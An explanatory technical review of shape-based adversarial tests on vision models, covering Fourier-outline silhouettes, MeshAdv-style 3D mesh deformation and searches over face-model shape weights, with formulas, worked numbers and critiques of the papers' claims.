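The factor e^{it} has length 1, so the distance from the centre depends only on the bracket. There the second arrow turns |k − 1| times relative to the first, lining up with it once per turn, so the curve has |k − 1| lobes. Farris (1996) proved in *Wheels on Wheels on Wheels* that, for sums of any length, a curve has m-fold rotational symmetry exactly when all its frequencies k leave the same remainder on division by m and that remainder shares no factor with m other than 1.

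| Added to c_1 = 1 at strength 0.2 | Lobes | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| c_{-1} | 2 | ellipse |
| c_2 | 1 | egg |
| c_{-2} | 3 | rounded triangle |
| c_3 | 2 | peanut |
| c_{-3} | 4 | four corners with hollow sides |

Adding both c_3 and c_{-3} to c_1 gives a twofold symmetry, like a peanut, because 1, 3 and −3 are all odd. Adding both c_2 and c_{-2} to c_1 gives no rotational symmetry. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that c_2 and c_{-2} might give the twofold symmetry, and c_3 and c_{-3} a threefold one, like a cloverleaf. This mistake does not affect their search, but it would mislead anyone trying to infer a shape from a coefficient.

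With K = 25 there are 51 coefficients, one for each k from −25 to 25. Each is a complex number, so the search adjusts 102 real numbers, far fewer than the image's 50,176 pixels. Wang and colleagues count 51 parameters in one place and 2(2K + 1), which is 102, in another. Of the 102 numbers, two set the figure's position, one its size, one its orientation, and one the point where the circuit of the outline starts, which leaves 97 for shape in the geometric sense.

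### Filling in the outline

A classifier needs pixels, so the program has to decide which pixels lie inside the curve. It uses the winding number, which counts how many times the moving point circles a given pixel. For an outline that does not cross itself and runs anticlockwise, the count is 1 inside and 0 outside. Wang and colleagues approximate it at the pixel (x₀, y₀) by a sum over N evenly spaced values of t:

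W(x₀, y₀) ≈ (1/N) Σ [(f − x₀)g' − (g − y₀)f'] / [(f − x₀)² + (g − y₀)²],

where f' and g' are the rates at which f and g change with t. Each term measures how fast the line from the pixel to the moving point is turning. At the centre of the rounded triangle, the term is 0.5 at each lobe and 1.75 midway between lobes. Six sample points therefore give W ≈ 1.125, and twelve give 1.005.

If the curve crosses itself, W can take other values. The two halves of a figure of eight have winding numbers 1 and −1. The program takes the absolute value and caps it at 1, so it paints both halves white.

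The program then uses the chain rule to calculate how the target label's probability responds to each coefficient. For each pixel, it multiplies the probability's sensitivity to that pixel by the pixel's sensitivity to the coefficient, then adds up the products over all pixels. It changes the coefficients slightly in the direction that raises the probability, redraws the silhouette and repeats.

A perfectly sharp filled shape jumps from black to white at its edge and is flat everywhere else, so no pixel has a useful gradient. Li, Lukáč and colleagues (2020) explain this problem for drawings in general in *Differentiable Vector Graphics Rasterization for Editing and Learning*, and it also arises in rendering 3D objects. They solve it by anti-aliasing, which gives pixels on the edge an intermediate brightness. In Wang's method, the error in the finite sum softens the edge. A follow-up by Wang's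 group, *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), includes code with 1,000 sample points and a 200-by-200 grid. For a circle of radius 0.3 on that grid, whose sides have length 1, W climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 over about a quarter of a pixel midway between two sample points, so only a few scattered pixels along the outline have a useful gradient. More sample points would draw the shape more accurately but leave fewer pixels to guide the search.

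### The two penalties

Without restraint, the search tends to produce spiky, tangled outlines. Wang and colleagues add up the sizes of the slow and fast arrows separately,

S_fund = |c_1| + |c_{-1}| and S_harm = Σ |c_k| over |k| ≥ 2,

and penalise the outline by

max(0, λS_harm − S_fund) + Σ max(0, |c_k| − γS_fund), with the sum again over |k| ≥ 2.

Wang and colleagues give λ = 2 and γ = 0.25 as example settings. With these values, the first term limits the combined length of the fast arrows to half that of the slow arrows, and the second limits each fast arrow to a quarter of the slow arrows' combined length. They call these constraints on signal energy, although energy normally means a sum of squares and they sum the lengths without squaring them.

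The rounded triangle has S_fund = 1 and S_harm = 0.2. The first term is max(0, 0.4 − 1) = 0 and the second is max(0, 0.2 − 0.25) = 0, so the penalty is zero. Raising c_{-2} to 0.3 would give a penalty of 0.05. 0.25 is also the value at which the triangle's sides become flat, and above it they bend inwards, so a three-leaved clover made from these two coefficients alone would always have a positive penalty.

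The penalties do not prevent crossings. A sufficient condition for an outline not to cross itself is

Σ |k||c_k| < |c_1|, with the sum over every k except 1,

because then no combination of the other arrows can cancel the distance that c_1 puts between two points of the curve. The frequency k appears in this condition but not in the penalties. With c_1 = 1 and c_25 = 0.25, both penalties are zero, yet 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 and the outline crosses itself many times. Limiting the length of a displacement field's arrows fails to rule out folds for much the same reason. Wang and colleagues themselves saw crossings and stray tails in outlines with K = 8.

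### Splines and grids

A shape can also be described by a chain of short curves through movable points, or by a list of which pixels are white. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, made every pixel of a mask a parameter. Gradients are then easy to compute, but nothing keeps the white pixels together. The method needed one penalty to make white pixels cluster and another to push in-between values towards white, and still required smoothing the gradient to remove stray pixels. Unlike a single outline that does not cross itself, a pixel grid can represent separate pieces and holes, such as the hole in a mug's handle.

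In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) joined anchor points with splines, smooth curves that each depend on four neighbouring points. They confined each anchor to its own sector of a circle so that the outline wouldn't cross itself, but this also prevents it from curling back like a hook. Moving one anchor changes only the nearby part of the outline, whereas changing one Fourier coefficient moves nearly all of it. Splines would therefore make it easier for a tester to lengthen an animal's tail without changing its legs.

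One reason Wang and colleagues give for using Fourier outlines is that spline methods often have no gradient and must rely on slow trial and error. The 2023 spline attack does work by trial and error, but its designers chose such a search because an attacker usually cannot see inside the detector. Li and colleagues had already computed gradients for Bézier curves, a common kind of spline, and *Adversarial Doodles* (2023) used their program to optimise drawn strokes that fool a classifier. The remaining difficulties are practical. Liu et al. (2026), in *CubicSplat*, find that the faster of Li's two methods can be numerically unstable and that the other requires a lot of computation at high resolution. Fourier outlines are compact and always closed, but other smooth outlines can also be optimised with gradients.

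### Silhouettes for a thousand labels

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues chose a target label and adjusted the coefficients to maximise its probability, subject to the penalties. They did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet121, VGG16 and MobileNetV2) and two transformers (ViT-B-16 and Swin-B). An attempt succeeded if the network ranked the target label first. The success rate rose with K on every network. Above K = 20, it exceeded 96% on most of them and reached about 90% on Swin-B.

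For the label "tench", a freshwater fish, an outline with K = 10 looks like a fish, and ResNet-50's next predictions included a salmon and a hammerhead shark. ResNet-50 classified an outline with K = 25 as "golden retriever" with 81.5% confidence, and its next predictions were all retrievers and spaniels. Wang and colleagues see ears and paws in this outline but acknowledge that it looks more abstract to people. For the polar bear, confidence rose from 1.14% at K = 5 to 98.86% at K = 25.

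These results establish that texture is not necessary for a confident label. The related guesses also suggest that the networks associate similar outlines with similar animals. The rise in confidence with K is weaker evidence for Wang and colleagues' interpretation, that confidence depends on how faithfully the outline renders geometric detail. Any outline with K = 5 can also be drawn with K = 25 by setting the extra coefficients to zero, so a perfect search could never do worse at the higher setting. Confidence would therefore rise in the same way even if the added detail meant nothing to a person.

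For some labels, the silhouette probably has no recognisable connection to the class. The success rate was above 96%, so fewer than 40 labels failed, yet ImageNet's classes include velvet and lakeside, which have no outline that anyone would recognise. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to name the silhouettes. They also do not report whether a second network gives a silhouette the same label as the network it was made for, which would help to separate shapes that networks generally associate with a class from the quirks of a single network.

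The experiment runs in the opposite direction to a robustness test, and a network could pass either one and fail the other. The experiment starts from a label and searches for any outline that the network classifies under it, so a success shows that the network classifies at least one outline as a tench. A robustness test would start from a real tench, vary its outline within the range that people still recognise as a tench, and search for a misclassification.

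The same formula could serve for the robustness test. Given N evenly spaced points on a traced silhouette, each coefficient is approximately

c_k = (1/N) Σ F(t_j) e^{−ikt_j},

and the tester can alter the coefficients and redraw the animal. The hard part would be choosing the limits. The lobe rule shows that c_7 puts six ripples around a circle, but no coefficient stands for a longer neck or thicker legs. Natural variation of that kind changes many coefficients together, and a separate range for each would mostly admit animals that do not exist.

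Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase*, came closer to such a test. They altered the Fourier components of real animal silhouettes, and 68 people and three networks sorted the results into nine categories. One version removed all components above a cutoff, and another kept their sizes but randomised their phases, which determine where the ripples fall along the outline. People did slightly worse with randomised phases than with the components removed, while the networks did significantly better. Part of the networks' gain may have come from avoiding unnaturally smooth outlines, because giving the components typical sizes, which carried no information about the animal, also helped. But ViT and Swin did better still with the animal's own sizes. Both transformers can evidently use the general roughness of an outline,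 much like a texture, even when the bumps are in the wrong places. Optimising a silhouette to receive a particular label could exploit the same cue.

### The smallest region that keeps a label

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues multiplied a photograph by the white shape, which blacked out everything outside the outline. They then adjusted the coefficients to shrink the visible region while keeping ResNet-50's confidence in the correct label high. For a photograph of a racket, the region shrank from 54% of the image to 3.95% over 1,200 steps and settled on the racket's head. For a candle, the flame and wick were enough, at 1.68% of the image, or roughly 840 pixels. More coefficients allowed a tighter fit. For a tench, the region fell from 18.78% of the image with an ellipse (K = 1) to 4.21% with K = 8.

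Conversely, they also looked for the smallest region whose removal changes the label. Covering the teeth and dorsal fin of a great white shark, 26% of the image, changed the network's label to hammerhead. Covering a boxer dog's face, 11% of the image, changed the label to basenji.

Wang and colleagues present the windows as a sharper picture of what the network relies on than the blurred heat maps drawn by Grad-CAM, a standard method. However, the windows have sharp edges because the method can't draw any other kind. A region that is sufficient for a label also may not be the one the network relies on when it classifies the full photograph. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) shows that CIFAR-10 images can be reduced to sparse sets of pixels and still receive their label with at least 99% confidence. A Fourier window selects a compact patch instead of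 scattered pixels because its outline has to be one smooth curve. This makes the result easier to read, but it doesn't make it a better account of the network.

The window's outline could also affect the label, since the first experiment showed that an outline alone can be enough to produce one. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested for this effect by blacking or greying out the main object in ImageNet photographs, then repeating the test with the mask cut into four pieces and moved to opposite corners. For sunglasses and obelisks, ResNet-50 got some information about the class from the shape of the intact mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) also shows that a mask's shape alone can reveal the class.

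Wang and colleagues recognise the risk and recommend K = 6 as a compromise. They could have checked directly by filling the finished window with plain grey, because if the network still gave the same label, that label would have to come from the outline. They also contrast the network's dependence on a few parts with human perception of the whole. The reversed test needs a comparison with people to support this contrast, since someone who cannot see a boxer dog's face may also struggle to name its breed.

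### A white patch over a person

The third experiment used object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and give each box a confidence score. Wang and colleagues placed a plain white Fourier shape over a person in a photograph and adjusted its outline to lower the score. In one comparison, the confidence of the detector YOLOv3 stayed between 93.2% and 94.9% when the shape was a rectangle, ellipse, triangle or star of similar area, but fell to 15.9% with the optimised shape. Across 140 photographs, the attack grew stronger as K increased, and it also worked on two other detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS.

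Matching the area rules out the simplest explanation, that the optimised patch hides more of the person. The comparison is still uneven, because only the Fourier shape was optimised. A branching patch can also reach more parts of the body than a compact one of the same area. An ellipse optimised in the same way would have been a better control, and could be produced by setting K = 1.

The infrared follow-up did optimise simpler outlines, but not an ellipse. Yong and colleagues report that the mean confidence of YOLOv3 fell by 0.32 at K = 3, 0.51 at K = 4 and 0.72 at K = 6. A fairly simple outline chosen by a search can therefore lower confidence considerably, and adding detail up to K = 6 lowers it further. At K = 8 the fall was slightly smaller, 0.70, although every K = 6 outline was still available. The search also tries to keep the patch small, so this may reflect a different trade-off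 between patch size and loss of confidence, or a failure to find the best outline.

Yong and colleagues also trained YOLOv3 further on patched images, and the results are better evidence that the contour itself matters. Training on plain shapes such as rectangles, triangles and stars did not protect it against new optimised outlines, but training on optimised Fourier shapes made it more resistant. In all these detector tests, though, the person's own shape stays the same and only the shape of the object in front changes. The tests measure robustness to occlusion by an awkwardly shaped object, and a detector that fails them might still detect people of unusual build reliably.

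## Deforming 3D meshes through a differentiable renderer

With a 3D model, a tester can reshape the object itself, instead of something in front of it, and then draw it from any side. Most such models are triangle meshes, which consist of a list of vertices, points with three coordinates each, and a list of faces, triangles whose corners are vertices. A cube needs 8 vertices and 12 faces, but the meshes in the experiments below can have more than 10,000 vertices. If every vertex of such a mesh can move freely, the shape has over 30,000 parameters, about a fifth of the number of brightness values in a 224-by-224 colour photograph, and no single parameter has a meaning that an engineer could use.

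### From a vertex to a label

A renderer is a program that draws the mesh, and a differentiable renderer also calculates how each pixel would change if the mesh changed slightly. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, describe the steps. The renderer first finds the normal of each face, an arrow of length 1 at right angles to it. For a face with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃, this is the cross product (v₁ − v₂) × (v₂ − v₃) divided by its own length. The normal n determines how much light the face receives:

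s = a + Σ l_j max(d_j · n, 0).

Here, a is the ambient light, which reaches every face equally, l_j is the strength of lamp j, and d_j is the direction towards it. A face gets all of a lamp's light when it points straight at the lamp and none when it points away. The renderer multiplies s by the colour of the surface and then determines which face is visible at each pixel.

Moving a vertex therefore affects the picture in two ways. It tilts the surrounding faces, which changes their shading, and it moves their edges, which can change the face that a pixel shows. Shading changes gradually, but the visible face changes in a jump. Liu and colleagues leave out the jump, on the grounds that an infinitesimally small movement doesn't change which face is visible. Their update for the vertex positions V is

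V ← V − γ (∂C/∂I)(∂I/∂N)(∂N/∂V).

C is a loss that falls as the correct label becomes less likely or a chosen wrong label becomes more likely. I is the image, N is the set of normals, and γ is the step size. From right to left, the three factors describe how the normals change with the vertices, how the pixels change with the normals, and how the loss changes with the pixels. An attack usually takes fewer than ten steps.

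If a corner of a face lies at a distance h from the opposite edge and moves a small distance δ out of the plane of the face, the face's normal tilts by about δ/h radians. A sphere of radius 1 with 10,000 vertices has about 20,000 faces, and h is about 0.033. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues let each vertex move by at most 0.002 along each axis. On this sphere, a movement of 0.002 out of the plane tilts the normal by 0.002/0.033 ≈ 0.061 radians, or 3.5 degrees. If a lamp of strength 1 lights a white face at 45 degrees, this tilt changes the face's brightness by 0.061 × sin 45° ≈ 0.043, almost three times the ImageNet pixel bound of 4/255. If the sphere fills a 224-pixel image, the vertex has moved by less than a quarter of a pixel.

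The same vertex displacement tilts the faces of a finer mesh further because they are smaller, so limiting displacement does not limit the change in shading. Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices before attacking, to give the search more freedom.

Liu and colleagues used this method to make ResNet-101 label a loggerhead turtle an "assault rifle" with 87% confidence and a banana a "slug" with 91% confidence. On a poster, they also show a jaguar model that they reshaped so that the network classified it as a cat from one side and a dog from another.

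### MeshAdv's smoothness penalty

An unrestrained search can leave a surface covered in spikes. Xiao and colleagues minimise the sum of a classification cost and λ times a penalty on uneven movement:

Σ_i Σ_{q in N(i)} ‖Δv_i − Δv_q‖².

Δv_i is the displacement of vertex i from its original position, and N(i) is the set of vertices that share an edge with it. Suppose one vertex rises by 0.003 and its neighbour by 0.001. Their displacements differ by 0.002, whose square is 0.000004. The sum counts the pair twice, once from each vertex, so the pair contributes 0.000008. If the neighbour sinks by 0.001 instead, the difference is 0.004 and the contribution is 0.000032. If both rise by 0.003, the pair contributes nothing.

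The penalty allows large changes of proportion. If an object is stretched by 10%, the displacements at the two ends of an edge of length 0.04 differ by up to 0.004, so each such pair again contributes up to 0.000032. On an object two units long and 224 pixels wide, the same stretch moves the tips by 0.1 units, or about 11 pixels. The search is unlikely to make such changes, however, because the penalty for a stretch adds up along the whole object, while small bumps can be confined to the places where they affect the label most.

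### MeshAdv's tests

Xiao and colleagues used 3D models of seven kinds of object: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa. All the surfaces had one uniform colour, so a network could rely only on outline and shading. For each class, they rendered 72 pictures with random camera positions and lighting, using only combinations for which DenseNet and Inception-v3 both gave the right label. They then tried to make each network label each of the 504 pictures as each of the other six classes, a total of 3,024 targeted attacks per network.

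Attacks that moved the vertices succeeded 100% of the time against DenseNet and 99.8% of the time against Inception-v3. When Xiao and colleagues counted only the hardest target for each class, the rates were 100% and 98.6%. They gave every search the exact camera position and lighting, and the network classified the same picture that the search had optimised.

Xiao and colleagues checked the labels by showing people each altered picture for two seconds and asking them to choose between the true class and the target class. Of 3,820 answers from 49 people, 99.29% were correct. This is good evidence that the altered aeroplanes did not look like bicycles, although with only two options a person can succeed on a fairly vague impression. It does not support the researchers' claim that the changes are barely noticeable, because the participants were not asked to compare an altered object with the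 original.

The attack is much less reliable when the camera moves. Xiao and colleagues optimised one shape for 5, 10 or 15 views at once and tested it on 20 new views from the same range of horizontal angles:

| Views used in the search | 45° to 60° | 35° to 70° | 15° to 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Five views across 15 degrees lie only three or four degrees apart, yet a third of the attacks failed on views from within that range. Liu and colleagues also tested their shapes on 500 views. A shape optimised for one view fooled the network in 0.6% of cases, and a shape optimised for five views in 3.6%. Adversarial lighting fooled it far more often, in 29.4% and 64.2% of cases respectively.

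Xiao and colleagues also rendered their altered meshes in Mitsuba, a slower renderer that simulates light more realistically. With the camera and lights unchanged, DenseNet mislabelled 59.8% of the images and Inception-v3 60.9%, but they rarely gave the attack's target label. Inception-v3's error rate ranged from 32.1% for attacks targeting "chair" to 83.3% for those targeting "bicycle". Some of these errors may be unrelated to the attack, because the original meshes had passed the accuracy check only in the first renderer, and the paper gives no error rate for unaltered meshes in Mitsuba.

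For a scene with unknown settings, they estimated the camera position by matching the object's silhouette, and the lighting by matching its brightness, then varied both estimates slightly during the search. The classifier labelled Mitsuba's rendering of an airliner altered this way as a "hammerhead". This single example shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

### Shading or proportion?

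Stretching a box-shaped table top to twice its length changes its outline but not the directions its faces point, so under distant lamps the faces keep the same brightness. The term ∂N/∂V in Liu's update therefore contributes nothing for this movement, and the predicted effect on the classifier is exactly zero, however strongly the classifier relies on the proportions of tables. A method that calculates gradients only through shading cannot find this kind of failure.

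Small bumps have the opposite effect, changing the shading but barely moving the outline. The attacks by Liu and colleagues depend on shading by construction. Those by Xiao and colleagues could also use the outline, because their renderer, the Neural Mesh Renderer, includes an approximate gradient for moving edges. However, Xiao and colleagues found the largest movements in strongly curved regions near the camera. Their explanation is that moving a vertex there greatly changes the normals, and therefore the shading. The poor results from new views also fit this account, since a pattern of light and dark tuned to one picture would fall on different pixels when the camera moves.

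Such an attack may therefore resemble pixel noise produced by denting a surface, but the attacker cannot set each pixel separately because the pattern has to come from one connected surface under one set of lights. The changes can also be far larger than a pixel bound allows. When Liu and colleagues compared edits to lighting and geometry, the largest change to a pixel value ranged from 0.12 to 0.82. Shapes they optimised to fool ResNet also fooled other networks, including DenseNet in 40.1% of cases, VGG in 58.9%, AlexNet in 70.3% and SqueezeNet in 71.1%.

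A tester could separate the two effects by rendering each altered mesh under ambient light alone, which would give every face of a uniformly coloured object the same brightness and leave only a silhouette. If the original and altered silhouettes received the same label, the attack must have worked through shading. Neither group reports this test. Without it, MeshAdv's success rates show that slight relief on a smooth surface can change a label, but they provide little evidence about whether the same networks would recognise a chair with unusually long legs.

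That would require a deformation with a few meaningful parameters. To lengthen a chair's legs, for example, the program could multiply the height z of every leg vertex by 1 + θ and raise the seat and back to match. The single number θ has an obvious meaning, and people could judge how large it can get before the chair becomes a bar stool. A grid search or another gradient-free method would be enough to explore it.

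Researchers in 3D modelling already make shape changes of this kind, though not to test classifiers. *ShapeUP* (2026), which covers 3D object editing, reserves 30% of its benchmark for edits that alter an object's overall shape, proportions or style while keeping its identity. *3D Shape Augmentation with Content-Aware Shape Resizing* (2024) describes a way to resize existing models to create training data. Because implausible shapes would contaminate that data, 150 people compared groups of resized objects and chose the group that made more sense. The same check would suit a robustness test, with participants also asked to name each object.

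### Broken surfaces and artificial pictures

Moving vertices can push one part of a mesh through another. MeshAdv penalises sharp differences in movement only between vertices that share an edge. The upper and lower surfaces of a thin aeroplane wing meet only at the rim, so each can move smoothly, with almost no penalty, until they pass through each other in the middle. The renderer will still draw the result, although no solid object could have that shape.

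Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, combine a penalty that keeps the vertices close to their original positions, one that smooths the surface to discourage self-intersection, and one that controls edge lengths. They also keep the list of faces fixed. These measures make a broken mesh less likely but do not rule one out.

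The pictures themselves are a further limitation. The renderers in both 2018 papers assume matt surfaces and distant lamps, and leave out shadows and light that bounces from one surface to another. Xiao and colleagues use this against the work by Liu's group, arguing that with a custom renderer it is difficult to tell whether a weakness comes from the renderer or the altered object. Their own losses in Mitsuba suggest that the concern applies to them as well. Manufacturing adds another difficulty. On an object 20 centimetres across, a displacement of 0.002 in a model two units wide is 0.2 millimetres, about the thickness of one layer from an ordinary plastic 3D printer. (Whether failures on rendered objects also occur in photographs comes up in a later section.)

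### Attacks after MeshAdv

Later researchers have paid more attention to surface patterns than to shape. In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 works on attacks and differentiable rendering, and counted 15 that alter texture and seven that alter geometry. The seven include simulated rain and snow that mislead motion-estimation systems, and altered objects for laser scanners, so very few concern the shape of objects in images given to a classifier.

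Huang and colleagues provide the most useful follow-up to MeshAdv. They reconstructed 100 objects from a few views each and looked for changes that would make a classifier give a chosen label from random viewpoints. When they altered only the geometry and required a natural-looking result, they hardly ever succeeded, and they left those results out of their tables. MeshAdv's success rate of nearly 100% came from a different task. Xiao and colleagues attacked a uniformly coloured object from one known viewpoint, where shading is the only surface pattern. A textured object seen from every side gives a network other cues that small bumps do not remove.

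Huang and colleagues also built a stronger version of MeshAdv that could change the colour of each vertex without limit as well as its position. It succeeded in 99.90% of pictures on ResNet-101, the network it was optimised for, but rarely transferred to other networks, succeeding in only 4.91% on ResNet-50, 2.93% on Swin-B and 2.39% on ViT-B/16. These figures are not directly comparable with the 40% to 71% transfer that Liu and colleagues report, because a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.

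Their own method changes texture indirectly, through the parameters of the model that reconstructed the object, and this transfers much better. Adding vertex movements raised the success rate on the ten other networks by an average of 4.3 percentage points when the attack was optimised for ResNet-101, and 6.4 points when it was optimised for DenseNet-121. On ViT-B/16 the gain was only about one point in each case. The attack still depended mainly on texture. They also printed 20 of the altered objects and filmed them from all sides. The networks gave the target label in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the network and the background. These objects also had altered textures, so the result doesn't show that a change of shape alone would survive printing.

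The move towards texture has continued. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a shift from flat printed patches, which often fail when the viewpoint changes, to the surfaces of 3D objects such as vehicles. *Tex3D* (2026) applies differentiable rendering to models that control robots from images and instructions, and deliberately leaves the objects' geometry unchanged. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025), Hull, Yang and colleagues attack scenes made of many small coloured blobs instead of triangles. One of their attacks hides patterns that appear only from certain angles, so a detector misjudges a car only from some directions.

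Work that alters geometry often uses inputs other than images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that take in 3D data directly. One of its attacks works in rounds, tightening the limit on deformation after each success and relaxing it after each failure. Hu and colleagues test their wrinkle attack on recent image models, but it bends a flat photograph rather than a mesh. None of these experiments measures how a current classifier responds when a 3D object's proportions change.

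## Searching the shape coefficients of a face model

Attacks that move each vertex freely tend to dent a surface instead of changing its proportions, and Fourier coefficients have no natural limits. A statistical shape model deals with both problems by learning from scans which parts of an object vary together, and by how much. Egger, Smith and colleagues (2019) survey twenty years of such models for faces in *3D Morphable Face Models*, and mention others for bodies, hands, animals and cars.

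### A mean face plus weighted directions

To build the model, a program fits the same mesh to every scan, so that a given vertex always marks the same place, such as the tip of the nose. Averaging the vertex positions gives the mean face. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the scanned faces vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction moves all the vertices together, by different amounts. A new face is

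v = v̄ + w₁σ₁e₁ + w₂σ₂e₂ + …

Here v contains the coordinates of all the vertices, v̄ is the mean face, and e₁ is the first direction. The scanned people have standard deviation σ₁ along that direction, and the weight w₁ is the number of standard deviations the new face lies from the mean.

In an invented example, the model records only the width and height of a face, with a mean of 140 by 190 mm. One standard deviation along the first direction adds 6 mm of width and 8 mm of height, which makes the whole face larger. One standard deviation along the second adds 4 mm of width and subtracts 3 mm of height, which makes the face squarer. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, the width is 140 + 6 − 8 = 138 mm and the height is 190 + 8 + 6 = 204 mm, so the face is longer and narrower than the mean.

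The weights measure the size of a change relative to the variation among people. If they follow a normal distribution, about 4.6% of people lie more than two standard deviations from the mean along any one direction. A tester who finds a failure when coefficient seven equals 2.3 may not know how that coefficient changes a face, but does know that about one person in 50 is at least that far from average along it.

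*Learning a model of facial shape and expression from 4D scans* (Li, Bolkart and colleagues, 2017) introduced FLAME, the face model used in the experiments below. Its mesh has 5,023 vertices, or 15,069 coordinates, and its shape directions come from 3,800 scans of heads in the United States and Europe. The first 90 directions capture 98% of the variation among those heads. Separate parameters open the jaw, turn the head and change the expression, so a tester can change the shape of a face without changing its expression.

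### What a range of two standard deviations admits

When a face model has many weights, limiting each one to between −2 and 2 excludes most people but still allows extremely unusual faces. If 30 weights are independent and standard normal, only 0.954³⁰, or about a quarter, of the people described by the model have all 30 within the range. The range also includes faces with all 30 weights at a limit. The squared distance from the mean, Σw², is 120 for such a face but about 30 for a typical person, and only about one person in a trillion would be that far out.

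Egger and colleagues note that, with d weights, typical faces lie about √d from the mean rather than close to it, and faces much further out become caricatures. One proposal in their survey therefore keeps every generated face at exactly that distance. A robustness test could use the same rule to exclude the extreme corners but still allow faces with one very unusual feature.

A standard deviation also depends on who was scanned. Many tests take their surface colours from the Basel Face Model. Li and colleagues describe its original version as based on 200 young, mostly Caucasian adults. *Morphable Face Models* (2017) presents a revised version with more people over 40, still scanned without beards or make-up. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) warns that even the revised model does not represent the human population. A skin colour two standard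 deviations from the Basel mean may be common in much of the world even if it is rare among the 200 people originally scanned.

### A policy that proposes faces

In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) searched FLAME's shape weights together with Basel texture weights for faces that mislead face verification, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a program computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The pictures count as a match if the similarity is above a set threshold.

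This task needs no new label when the shape weights change. New weights create a new person, so a classifier that names people would need a new label. Ruiz and colleagues render both pictures from the same weights, one from the front and one from another angle, so the correct answer is always "same person".

Their search is a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that works from the network's scores and needs no gradients from the renderer. The policy is a normal distribution over the parameters, with a mean μ that the search adjusts and a fixed variance of 0.05. In each round, the program draws K settings ρ₁, …, ρ_K from it, renders a pair of pictures for each, and gives each pair a reward R that is higher when the similarity is lower. It then moves the mean:

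μ ← μ + η · (1/K) Σ (R_k − β)(ρ_k − μ)/0.05.

Here η is the step size and β is the baseline reward. The update moves the mean towards settings that score above β and away from settings that score below it.

In an example with a single weight and μ = 0.5, the proposals 0.7 and 0.4 give picture pairs with similarities of 0.40 and 0.50. If the reward is minus the similarity and the baseline is the average reward, −0.45, the first proposal's reward is 0.05 above the baseline and the second's is 0.05 below it. Their update terms are 0.05 × 0.2/0.05 = 0.2 and −0.05 × (−0.1)/0.05 = 0.1, which average 0.15. With η = 0.1, the mean μ rises to 0.515. The search repeats this until a pair's similarity falls below the threshold or 200 rounds have passed.

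(The paper defines the reward as the negative of the loss, which would steer the search towards faces that the network handles well. This is presumably a slip, since the searches did find errors.)

### Accuracy under random testing and under search

The first test varied 15 shape weights and 15 texture weights within two standard deviations, and paired a frontal view with a profile. The network, a ResNet-50 variant trained on photographs of real people, had scored 99.1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of such photographs. It scored 99% on 100 synthetic people drawn uniformly from the range, with an average similarity of 0.518 against a threshold of 0.298. In 100 runs of the search, its accuracy was 36% and the average similarity was 0.263.

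The close match between 99% and 99.1% is partly a coincidence. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* that half of the LFW pairs show two different people. Every synthetic pair shows one person, so a network that always answered "same person" would score 100% on the synthetic test and 50% on LFW.

The second test used 30 shape weights, 30 texture weights and two head angles. The head could turn up to 90 degrees left or right and tilt up to 22.5 degrees up or down. Ruiz and colleagues tested four networks whose accuracy on LFW was between 98.85% and 99.1%. ArcFace and CosFace are two loss functions for training such networks.

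| Accuracy (%) | Uniform draws | Gaussian draws | Random optimisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet-50 variant | 99.9 | 99.3 | 93 | 49 |
| CosFace, same network design | 99.9 | 99.6 | 86 | 57 |
| ArcFace, second ResNet variant | 99.8 | 97.7 | 73 | 34 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 100 | 99.8 | 96 | 58 |

The two sampling columns each use 1,000 draws, and the other two each use 100 runs. An accuracy of 34% under search means that 66 of 100 searches found at least one pair that the network got wrong, not that the network fails on 66% of faces. Its error rate was 0.2% on uniform draws, which cover the allowed range evenly and do not represent any real population.

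### Does the policy beat luck?

For the first network in the table, Ruiz and colleagues report 51 failures in 12,587 search iterations, against one failure in 1,000 uniform draws, and conclude that the search is 400% more sample efficient. The rates are 0.41% and 0.1%, so the search appears about four times as productive. But one failure in 1,000 draws is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%, a range that extends above the search's rate.

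The Gaussian draws count further against the claim. Their accuracy of 99.3% means seven failures in 1,000, a higher rate than the search produced. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the paper sets the standard deviation of these draws to half the width of the allowed range. If the range is centred on the mean, each limit is only one standard deviation away, so nearly a third of the drawn values would fall outside the range unless the program clips them. The Gaussian draws may therefore produce more failures because they include more unusual faces.

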